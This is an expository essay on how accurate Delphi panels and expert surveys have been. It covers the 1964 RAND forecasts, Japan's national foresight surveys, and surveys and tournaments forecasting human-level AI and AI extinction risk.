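Researchers can now run a panel with language models instead of recruiting people. In a 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues put 31 questions from a three-month forecasting tournament to twelve language models and compared the median of the models' answers with that of 925 human forecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate. Most of the individual models forecast poorly, so much of the models' combined accuracy came from taking the median.

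The same researchers then ran what amounts to one round of Delphi feedback. They showed two leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the median forecast of the human crowd and let them revise. Like Dalkey's students, the models moved in the right direction, and their accuracy improved by 17 to 28 percent. But a simple average of the model's first forecast and the human median was more accurate still.

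Delphi experiments with people should also routinely compare revised answers with a calculated average. A panelist who sees the median and revises is averaging informally, but most experimenters compare the revised answer with the panelist's first answer instead.

Models would make excellent subjects for such work, because an experimenter can run the same panel hundreds of times with and without reasons, or with a false median. But companies train them on much of the same text, so their forecasting errors are probably more alike than those of a mixed human panel, and twelve models may be only as informative as a few independent ones. Some models may also have read the answer to a question about the recent past, so only questions that are still open are a safe test. Both models in the feedback experiment are now several generations old, so the size of their gain is weak evidence about current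 models.

### From almanacs to distant forecasts

Dalkey thought almanac questions were a fair substitute for forecasts. He had seen a similar spread and convergence of answers in experiments with short-range predictions, though he wanted better-controlled tests to confirm the similarity. Sackman replied that facts about the past have nothing important in common with complex future events, except that people can hold opinions on both.

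Two of the experiments Rowe and Wright reviewed suggest that the type of question matters. Brockhoff (1975) found Delphi more accurate than face-to-face groups on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, although the forecasts may simply have been harder. Parenté and colleagues found that panels became more accurate over the rounds about when an event would happen, but not about whether it would happen. Organisers who ask a panel for the year in which a machine will exist are asking only about timing, where feedback helped, and are assuming that the machine will exist.

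Panelists' behaviour probably carries over to long-range forecasts better than the accuracy figures do. People who don't know an answer move towards the median whether the question concerns telephones in 1965 or machines in 2050. If anything, this tendency should be stronger for 2050. Some of Dalkey's students knew a related fact, such as the population of Africa, that limited how far they could sensibly move their answers. A forecaster looking 30 years ahead has fewer such facts, and the other panelists may have no more.

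The gains in accuracy, however, depend on somebody in the group knowing something useful, and nobody has shown how often that is true of events decades away. None of the experiments here scored forecasts that far ahead. The tournament forecasters could follow the news and learn from their scores, but most members of a panel forecasting 2050 will never see their scores.

For forecasts over longer periods, researchers have been able to check whether two panels agree. In a 1969 study by McLoughlin, two groups of experts independently forecast the same 55 developments. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' median dates had a standard deviation of about three and a half years. Martino, a leading writer on technological forecasting, called this highly consistent. Sackman took two standard deviations in each direction, which gave a band 14 years wide, and thought this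 very poor for events no more than about 20 years away.

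## Delphi forecasts of long-range technology, including early AI

Some long-range Delphi forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened. A 1964 RAND study is the best place to start because its panelists looked 50 years ahead and some of them forecast what we would now call AI.

### How the 1964 panels worked

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, questioned six panels, one each on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The rest included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

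Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, panelists proposed developments themselves. In the second, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among future periods for each development, and the organisers calculated the year by which each panelist thought it had a 50% chance of happening. In the third, panelists saw the majority's view, and in the fourth they also read the minority's reasons.

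Answers to repeated questions moved closer together, with the final interquartile range typically five eighths of the first. But the panels kept changing. In the automation panel, 42 percent of participants answered only one questionnaire and 15 percent answered all four. Gordon and Helmer also reworded many questions between rounds, so some of the narrowing may have come from new participants and clearer questions.

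### Translating machines

The science and automation panels both forecast translating machines. Gordon and Helmer printed most median dates only on charts, but they listed the developments in order of date and gave some dates in the text, so we can estimate the others. The science panel's median for "automated language translators" falls between 1971, its date for new lightweight materials, and 1975, its date for reliable weather forecasts. The automation panel specified a translator with correct grammar and expected it between 1974 and 1979.

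By 1970 the US Air Force was using a program to turn Russian texts into rough English. If rough translation counts, the science panel was right to within a few years. The automation panel specified "correct grammar", which programs did not reliably produce between many languages until about 2016, when developers switched to neural networks, so its forecast was about 40 years too early. The two forecasts were only a few years apart, so almost all the difference in their accuracy comes from the grammar condition.

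### A machine with an IQ above 150

The automation panel also considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. At least a quarter of those who answered said never. Gordon and Helmer then replaced this with a more definite question about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was 1995, with an interquartile range from 1985 to 2025. In the last questionnaire they explained that comprehending meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range shrank to 1984–2000.

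Clarifying the question made the panel more confident but less accurate. The range narrowed from 40 years to 16, which would usually count as progress in a Delphi. Language models that could read such questions, including the diagrams, appeared only in 2023 and took another year or two to reach scores of about that level. That was close to the upper end of the earlier range and more than 20 years after the end of the final one.

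IQ tests are an awkward measure of a machine, since a model may have been trained on similar questions. A strict judge might therefore choose a later date, but no reasonable judge would choose one before 2000.

The panel was probably wrong about more than the median. Gordon and Helmer asked the science, automation and space panels for the year by which they were 90 percent sure each development would have happened. That year was usually about 1.8 times as far away as the median year. This ratio gives a date of about 2011 for a machine expected in 1990, 26 years ahead, and about 2004 for controlled nuclear fusion, which the science panel expected in 1986. Neither had arrived by then, and nobody has yet built a fusion power station. Even well-calibrated forecasters should miss one in ten such dates, so two misses don't prove that these panels were overconfident, but the errors were large.

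The science panel answered the original, vaguer question about the most significant intelligence on earth, and agreed that the event would not happen for decades, if ever. That forecast has held up better than the automation panel's precise one, although it is unclear exactly what would prove it wrong.

The automation panel's forecast about looking up information was much more accurate. It expected computers to start searching legal information between 1974 and 1979, and a commercial service began doing so in 1973.

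| Development | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manned lunar landing | Between 1968 and 1970 | 1969 |
| Automated language translators | Between 1971 and 1975 | Rough translation in use by 1970 |
| Automated search of legal information | Between 1974 and 1979 | On sale from 1973 |
| Translator with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | About 2016 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (range 1980–2000) | No power station yet |
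| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (range 1984–2000) | Mid-2020s |

### How a forecast becomes a hit

More than 40 years later, Theodore Gordon, who had run the study with Helmer, gave what he called a cursory review of its forecasts in a handbook chapter on the Delphi method. He listed 13 that had been on target, including automated translation, and five big misses: fusion, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, limited weather control, a manned landing on Mars, and a world population below six billion in 2000.

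Thirteen out of 18 may overstate the panels' accuracy, because Gordon chose which developments to mention from the more than 100 for which the panels published dates. He also left out the dates, so translation counts as a success whether it arrived on time or 40 years late. Neither list includes the machine with an IQ above 150.

Several forecasts also became easier to satisfy when Gordon shortened them. The panel had expected "reliable" weather forecasts, but his list has "more reliable" ones. The panel had also forecast that companies would be able to produce synthetic protein economically as food, and that people would widely use and accept drugs to change their personalities. Gordon reduced these to "synthetic proteins" and "psychotropic drugs", and few people would deny that both exist.

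Other forecasts combined two developments. The automation panel expected "automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots" between 1990 and 2010. By 2010 drivers could buy cars that kept their distance from the car in front, but no country had automated its highways. Whether the forecast counts as a hit depends on how strictly it is judged.

Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually. One panelist pointed out that two people who agreed on every technical and political point could still give dates at opposite ends of the range if they read the question differently.

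A hit rate also depends on which forecasts organisers publish. In the second questionnaire, the organisers asked the automation panel to date the arrival of personal high-speed computers for the pocket and a permanent telephone number for each individual, but they published neither forecast. Gordon and Helmer explain that they dropped some questions that seemed relatively unimportant and had drawn very different answers. Without the panelists' dates, nobody can tell whether these two forecasts were among the study's best or wrong by decades.

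### The 1973 Delphi on AI

RAND's 82 panelists included 20 engineers and 14 mathematicians and logicians, but few can have specialised in AI, a field named less than ten years earlier. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) later ran a Delphi on AI alone. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* covered plausible applications of AI and their possible effects. Two of the four researchers worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto and two at the Stanford Research Institute, and they presented the study at the field's main international conference.

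Researchers have hardly used this study, although it should be the most direct early test of Delphi on AI, since people who worked in the field ran it and its forecasts are now more than 50 years old. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library listed only one citation of the paper. Unless someone compares its forecast dates with the outcomes, the study shows only that AI researchers had adopted the method by 1973. The RAND panels' forecasts are better evidence on accuracy, though the panelists were further from the subject.

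### Japan's national surveys

Japan has far more old forecasts to check. Its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since the early 1970s, now through its science policy institute, NISTEP. Experts answer each survey twice and forecast up to 30 years ahead. In the ninth survey, about 2,900 experts answered questions on 832 topics, according to NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010).

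It has also reviewed the first five surveys. *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* ("Were the Technologies Listed in Past Forecasting Surveys Realized?", 2010) reports that about 70 percent of the technologies had been realized in some form, and concludes that Delphi surveys are reliable to a certain extent.

The words "in some form" are important. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives realisation rates about 20 years after each survey and shows partly realised topics separately.

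| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The fifth survey did slightly better than the first if partial successes count, but only about a third as well if they don't. Whether Japan's panels got better or worse over two decades therefore depends on how much credit partial successes get. Evaluators judged the first survey in 1989 and the second in 1994, so part of the difference between surveys may come from the evaluators.

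Evaluators can mark very different outcomes as "partly realised". If a panel forecasts that hospitals will routinely use a robot for an operation, an evaluator could mark the forecast as partly realised whether one hospital has tried it once or half of them use it every week. NISTEP's ninth survey reduced this problem by asking for two dates, one for when a technology would be possible somewhere in the world and one for when people in Japan would be using it. This separates capability from adoption, which the early telecommunications panels often failed to do.

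The wording of the topics still matters. One topic in the ninth survey was a low-cost, large-area thin-film solar cell that converts at least 20 percent of sunlight into electricity. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the cell's efficiency, but people will disagree about what counts as "low-cost".

### Right event, wrong date

*Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* describes the usual measure of a Delphi forecast's predictive value, the realisation rate, which is the share of its technologies that somebody has put into practice. A panel can score well by choosing easy topics. The rate also doesn't measure whether the panel got the dates right, so a panel scores just as well if every technology arrives ten years late, provided the evaluation is done late enough.

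This may explain why the contributors to the 1969 Delphi, who reviewed their forecasts after only eight years, found them too optimistic. Suppose a panel forecasts that ten developments will arrive in five years, and all of them take 15. An evaluator who checks after eight years would find none and call the panel far too optimistic, while one who checks after 20 years would find all ten and call it perfect.

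The Japanese results suggest that timing was a problem there as well. All five surveys asked about the next 30 years, so some topics that had not been realised after 20 years were not yet due. But topics that panelists expected early were realised more often than the rest, so the panels had some idea of what would come first.

We also don't know how much the second round helped. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) found that seeing the first-round results changed the median date for about 20 percent of topics, usually by moving it two or three years later. The spread narrowed for about half of the topics, to around five years. Later dates are a sensible correction if panels tend to be optimistic, but adding two or three years would have improved the 1964 forecasts of translation or fusion only slightly.

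### Which fields did better

The realisation rate was high for the environment, safety, health care and the life sciences, and low for transport and energy. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure. In energy, transport, construction and space, evaluators also often blamed cost. This fits the RAND results, in which fusion and the Mars landing were among the least accurate forecasts.

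Information and communications were among neither the best nor the worst fields. Evaluators attributed their failures to technical problems but also, unusually, to substitute technologies that met the same need, especially in communications. In those cases the panel was wrong if the organisers' topic named a device, but may have been right if it named the service the device would provide. The European broadband panel of 1994, for example, was right about home connections before anyone knew how the telephone companies would deliver them.

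The distinction could matter even more for AI. The programs that eventually translated well learned from examples, so a panel asked when computers would translate by applying the rules of grammar would have had to answer "never" to be right. If the question had been only about the quality of the translation, the panel could have been right without knowing the method.

Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, also found that results depended on the field. They concluded that the surveys give useful ideas about the direction of technology in the distant future, and recommended paying balanced attention to majority and minority opinions. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, accepts that such forecasts are often inaccurate and proposes judging them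 by how well they separate uncertainty that better information could remove from uncertainty that it could not. That is a reasonable test for a government choosing fields to study, but it helps little if someone has to know whether a machine will exist in ten years or in forty.

### Forecasts that attract money

The United States had already promised to land on the Moon by the end of the decade, and was paying for it, when the space panel made what looks like the best forecast of 1964, the date of that landing. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panelists agreed unusually closely about the following 15 years, and attributed this to a firm timetable. The same panel expected a permanent lunar base and manned flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a landing on Mars by 2000. None of these happened. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972, and nobody paid for the later projects. Lack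 of money also held back machine translation. Its funding fell sharply after a committee advising American government agencies concluded in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators.

A panel may also influence research funding. Japan's science agency treated its Delphi surveys as a basic tool for planning research, and NISTEP organised the ninth around national goals such as healthy ageing and green growth. If officials fund what a panel expects, the panel will later seem to have foreseen it. It is hard to measure how often this happens. Yoda (2012), in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, asked experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises how they saw the effect on policy. Their answers show what they believed about their influence, but not how large it was.

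One of the 1964 panelists objected that a forecast which changes the outcome cannot be an honest forecast. Gordon and Helmer answered with some simple mathematics. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of arriving if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast add 5 points because funders take notice. If the panel announces a probability *x*, the actual chance is then

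*f*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.5*x*

If announcing an 80 percent chance of an event raises its probability to only 60 percent, the forecast is too high, whereas a forecast of 40 percent is right if announcing it raises the probability to 40 percent. Gordon and Helmer argued that at least one forecast always matches the probability that results from publishing it, whether publication makes the event more or less likely, so a panelist can give a consistent answer.

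This answers the panelist's objection but does not solve the problem of scoring. In the example, half of the 40 percent exists only because the panel made its forecast. If the technology arrives, an evaluator will record a hit without being able to tell how much the forecast contributed. In 1964 Gordon and Helmer emphatically rejected the idea that publishing their answers might change the course of history. Three years later, the main subject of Helmer's *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967) was the role of technological forecasts in shaping society.

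Gordon and Helmer used a partial remedy with the weapons panel, asking when each weapon would be ready under current policy and when it would be ready under a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panelists thought a crash programme would cut the wait by at least half. In the last round the organisers asked for a single date, leaving panelists to guess whether the government would launch such a programme, and the typical forecast became about 30 percent less precise. If organisers keep the two dates separate, they can later check which policy the government followed and score only the forecast that applied.

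## Surveys of AI researchers without feedback

Many of the best-known forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive come from one-time surveys. A Delphi starts by collecting the same kind of answers but takes more of the panelists' time, so it is worth running only if its final forecast is better than a survey's.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey that people still quote, the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were a 50 percent chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. In early 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put a very similar question to 849 people. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the median dates for a 50 percent chance were 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039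 among non-experts. Walsh's AI experts gave a median date at least ten years later than Müller and Bostrom's experts, whose answer was closer to that of Walsh's non-experts.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest series of these surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The 2022 edition used the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which invited researchers who had published in six conferences and journals and offered each respondent $50. Its response rate was 15 percent, normal for a survey of this size. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with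 strong views about AI risk would not be much more likely to reply. Researchers in industry, some of whom knew about systems that nobody outside their companies had seen, were only 61 percent as likely to reply as the average researcher.

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group of respondents instead got a question about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The organisers told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

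Each respondent gives three estimates, such as a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. The organisers fit a gamma curve to these estimates to get a cumulative probability for every future year. They then average the respondents' probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year when the average reaches 50 percent.

| Edition | Researchers contacted | Responses | 10% chance, every task | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation |
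|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran a fourth edition in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that one respondent had given a 90 percent chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve implied 99.98 percent. Adamczewski also fitted curves that match every point exactly, but this hardly changed the combined forecast, and the choice of average and the wording of the question matter much more.

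### The same question asked four ways

The organisers ask half the respondents for the year by which an event has a given chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it will happen by a given year. Anyone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both questions. The table shows the median answers in 2023, before curve fitting, as Adamczewski reports them.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
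|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task typically chose 2043. Those asked for the chance by 2043 typically said 30 percent, and gave 50 percent only for 2063. After curve fitting, the figures were 17 and 34 years. The organisers assigned people to the questions at random, so the difference comes from the question rather than from who answered it. Nobody knows which form of the question gives better forecasts. Perhaps people who see a list of years take it as a hint about how long such things take.

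The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. The median chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2043 was 30 percent, but the median chance of full automation of occupations by then was 2 percent. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too, so full automation should be at least as likely. Respondents also gave lower chances for their own job. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043 was 10 percent, a third of the median chance that it would be able to do every task.

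Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have predicted adoption despite the instructions. AI Impacts could test the first two explanations by adding the sentence about science to both questions and by asking some people about occupations without first asking about particular jobs.

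Respondents also seem to distinguish between automating most tasks and automating every task. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate 90 percent of human tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years. A forecast for "every task" may therefore depend mostly on which hard-to-automate task respondents think of.

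### What an average of inconsistent answers means

The 2047 date gives equal weight to the two forms of the question about tasks and leaves out the question about occupations. Half of the respondents answered one form, and their answers point to about 2040. The other half's answers point to about 2057. If only one form misleads people, the average is wrong by about half of the gap. If both mislead people in the same direction, averaging doesn't help. Equal weighting is reasonable when nobody knows which form is better, but we can't treat the result as the date researchers believe in.

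Averaging probabilities causes a further problem when opinion is split. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2080 at 0, 2, 5, 90 and 100 percent. The mean is about 39 percent, which none of them would accept, and the median is 5 percent. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers about occupations, with one large group near zero and another near 100 percent for 2080 and 2100. This split resembles Elton's example of a new service that would either succeed or have almost no customers.

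The mean also gives a lot of weight to people who answer "never", because the organisers enter that answer as 100 million years. Using the mean, the chance that machines can do every occupation does not reach 80 percent until 2843.

Adamczewski tried combining the answers on tasks and occupations and using the median instead. This gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The same survey can give a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on decisions the respondents did not make. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". Of seven articles he found that cited the survey's dates, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations.

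The 1,714 answers about tasks already give a close estimate of the average, and a larger sample would not remove errors that respondents share, including any caused by the question.

### What happened to the nearer milestones

Respondents also estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. An ability counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it in less than a year. In 2016, researchers expected AI to reach 20 of 32 such milestones within ten years, a period that has now ended.

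| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Later forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | – | A program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Still in the future in 2023 | Not by 2022 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2027 (2022 edition), 2025 (2023 edition) | 2023 or 2024 |
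| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | – | About 2023 |

These four are not a random sample of the milestones, and the Python forecasts are odd. The 2016 respondents were about right, but the 2022 respondents, who had six more years of evidence, forecast a date three years later, even though AI was about to reach the milestone. Even in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the combined forecast was 2025. Some respondents may have read the question more strictly, since it says that the system gets only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Others may not have known what the newest models could do. AI Impacts keeps a milestone in the survey whether or not AI has reached it, so the survey partly tests how well researchers follow their own field.

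More recent forecasts have also tended to predict slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts underestimated progress over the past 18 months, though they did better than superforecasters and the public.

### Why the dates moved

The date for machines that can do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months. New wording can't explain much of this, because the questions stayed almost the same. AI Impacts did change the order of some questions in 2023, which might matter in a survey this sensitive to context. But even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

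The sample changed more, from two conferences to six, and this could matter. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which conference people attended significantly affected every forecast. However, Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the whole group. The mix of countries could also shift the average. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. By 2023, the Asian group expected this only 11 years sooner than everybody else, so even a complete change in the mix of respondents would not produce a 13-year shift.

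New evidence is therefore the most likely cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after the 2022 survey closed. Forecasts for the nearer milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Seven of the 32 changes were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. All seven were towards earlier dates, and five were for language tasks, such as transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions and writing a bestseller. We would expect this pattern if chatbots had changed people's minds.

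But these figures don't show whether individuals changed their minds, because each edition uses a new sample. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. In 2019 they matched 49 of them, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant in so small a group, and the definition had changed slightly. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060, almost the same as the 2016 sample. A Delphi routinely records each person's first and second answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute now questions a panel about AI in repeated waves.

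The 13-year shift in 14 months also means that the 2022 respondents lacked information that was about to become public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the same month AI Impacts published its first results from that survey. A second round could have helped only if a panelist had seen the model and was free to write about it, which is unlikely.

### Would a second round expose the inconsistency?

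An ordinary Delphi would probably hide this gap. Organisers usually ask only for the year of a 50 percent chance, so the panel would converge on about 20 years and nobody would learn that the other form of the question gives 40. Using both forms and sending everyone the combined median would be no better. Suppose half the panel's answers imply 20 years and the other half's imply 40. The combined median is 30, and if everyone moves halfway towards it, the two halves end up at 25 and 35. The gap has halved and the median is still 30. The organisers would report growing agreement, though the panelists had only moved towards the average of two wordings.

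The AI Impacts surveys can't reveal the problem to respondents either. Each person gets only one form of the question, to avoid confusion, and is asked about either tasks or occupations. The organisers therefore know that the group's answers are inconsistent, but not whether any individual's are. Respondents also never see the curve the organisers fit to their answers.

In a better second round, the organisers would show panelists the contradictions in their own answers before showing them anyone else's. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2043, but a 2 percent chance of machines doing every occupation, would have to change one of the figures or explain the difference. The explanations would be useful even if no one changed a figure. If most panelists wrote that customers would still want human nurses, the organisers would know that the panelists had been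 answering a question about adoption. The organisers could also ask for these explanations on the next screen of a one-time survey, so this benefit does not depend on feedback from other experts.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel gave a much narrower range after the organisers clarified the question about a machine with an IQ above 150, but the new range ended more than 20 years too early. A researcher who notices the contradiction between tasks and occupations could move the date for tasks to 2093 or the date for occupations to 2043, and nothing in the survey shows which is closer to the truth.

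## AI forecasting panels in which members saw each other's views

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts answered alone. In four other projects, forecasters either could read one another's arguments or were questioned again months later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran three of these projects. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the fourth, the only Delphi among them.

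| Project | Panel | What members saw | Chances to revise | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Other members' forecasts and arguments | Any time until 31 October 2022 | Neither group materially moved the other |
| Structured debate, 2023 | 22 people, worried or sceptical about AI | The other side's forecasts and arguments | Throughout the project | Neither side moved substantially |
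| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | Published results only | One question repeated after nine months | Small rise in expected impact of AI |
| MIT Delphi, late 2025 | 272 experts | Histograms, summaries and anonymous comments | Up to twice | No figures in the paper |

### Four months of argument

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for questions about human extinction, because forecasters wait a very long time to learn whether they were right and nearer events that can stand in for extinction are hard to find.

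The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the chances that AI, nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic would cause a global catastrophe, and also answered dozens of questions about the next few years. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament was meant to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions goes with particular views about the long term.

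Superforecasters qualify through their forecasting record rather than expertise in a subject. Most of those in this tournament had finished in the top 2 percent in at least one year of the earlier intelligence-funded tournament on world politics. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks in general.

Participants first forecast alone. Then they worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later combined these teams so that the two groups had to engage with each other. In the fourth and final stage, teams read a summary of another team's arguments. There were prizes for accuracy, and according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers also wanted to reward written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

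The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate answers to the long-range questions, so they asked participants to guess what other participants would forecast and rewarded close guesses. Having to guess the superforecasters' median gave experts a good reason to find out how superforecasters think. But participants could earn the reward for understanding the other group even if both groups were wrong.

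*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' median was about 3 percent, roughly eight times as high. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan had been for experts to supply knowledge and superforecasters to supply skill with probabilities, so that together they would converge on good estimates.

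Many of the tournament's experts had thought about extinction for years, whereas Dalkey's students were guessing at numbers they had never thought about. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives a lot of attention to AI risk, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. People with settled views have less reason to change them in response to a stranger's estimate.

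The tournament was also a poor setting for changing minds. By the time the two groups met, participants had been working for months, and the organisers no longer required them to post on the forum. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants later said that comment threads did not suit such complicated questions and that they had wanted to talk by phone. Others thought the teams had encouraged people to defend their own side. The result is therefore good evidence that written debate between tired volunteers does not close a gap of this kind, but weaker evidence about discussion in general.

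The two groups' records also cannot settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

How a question is asked may affect forecasts more than discussion does. In a separate survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the risk of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Those who gave odds put the risk about a million times lower. The format would probably affect experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to probabilities, but even a small part of that effect would be larger than any change that four months of argument produced.

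### Looking for questions that would change minds

In 2023 the institute narrowed the subject to AI and brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers asked the two sides to find "cruxes" rather than to agree. These were questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change somebody's forecast for 2100.

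At the end, the worried group's median forecast was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, and neither group had moved substantially. Judging by the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer to one of the best crux questions would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

A single piece of evidence does little to change a sceptic's forecast because the two sides start so far apart. A probability of 0.12 percent is odds of about 1 to 830, and 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. To move from the first to the second, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the worried side is right as if it is wrong. Few events before 2030 could provide evidence that strong. A test result ten times as likely if the worried side is right would move the sceptic to about 1.2 percent.

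The two sides agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically useful thinking by 2100. For a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group gave a median probability of 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. After the debate, they still disagreed mainly about whether powerful AI would be disastrous, and how soon. A panel of these 22 people might have agreed fairly easily on when AI would reach a given capability, and the organisers could have reported a consensus about AI without resolving the dispute that the participants had met to discuss.

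### LEAP, a panel without feedback

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed the same people about AI roughly every month since June 2025, and the organisers plan to continue for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that LEAP collects one-time forecasts without teams or deliberation because debate in the tournament had generally not resolved disagreements.

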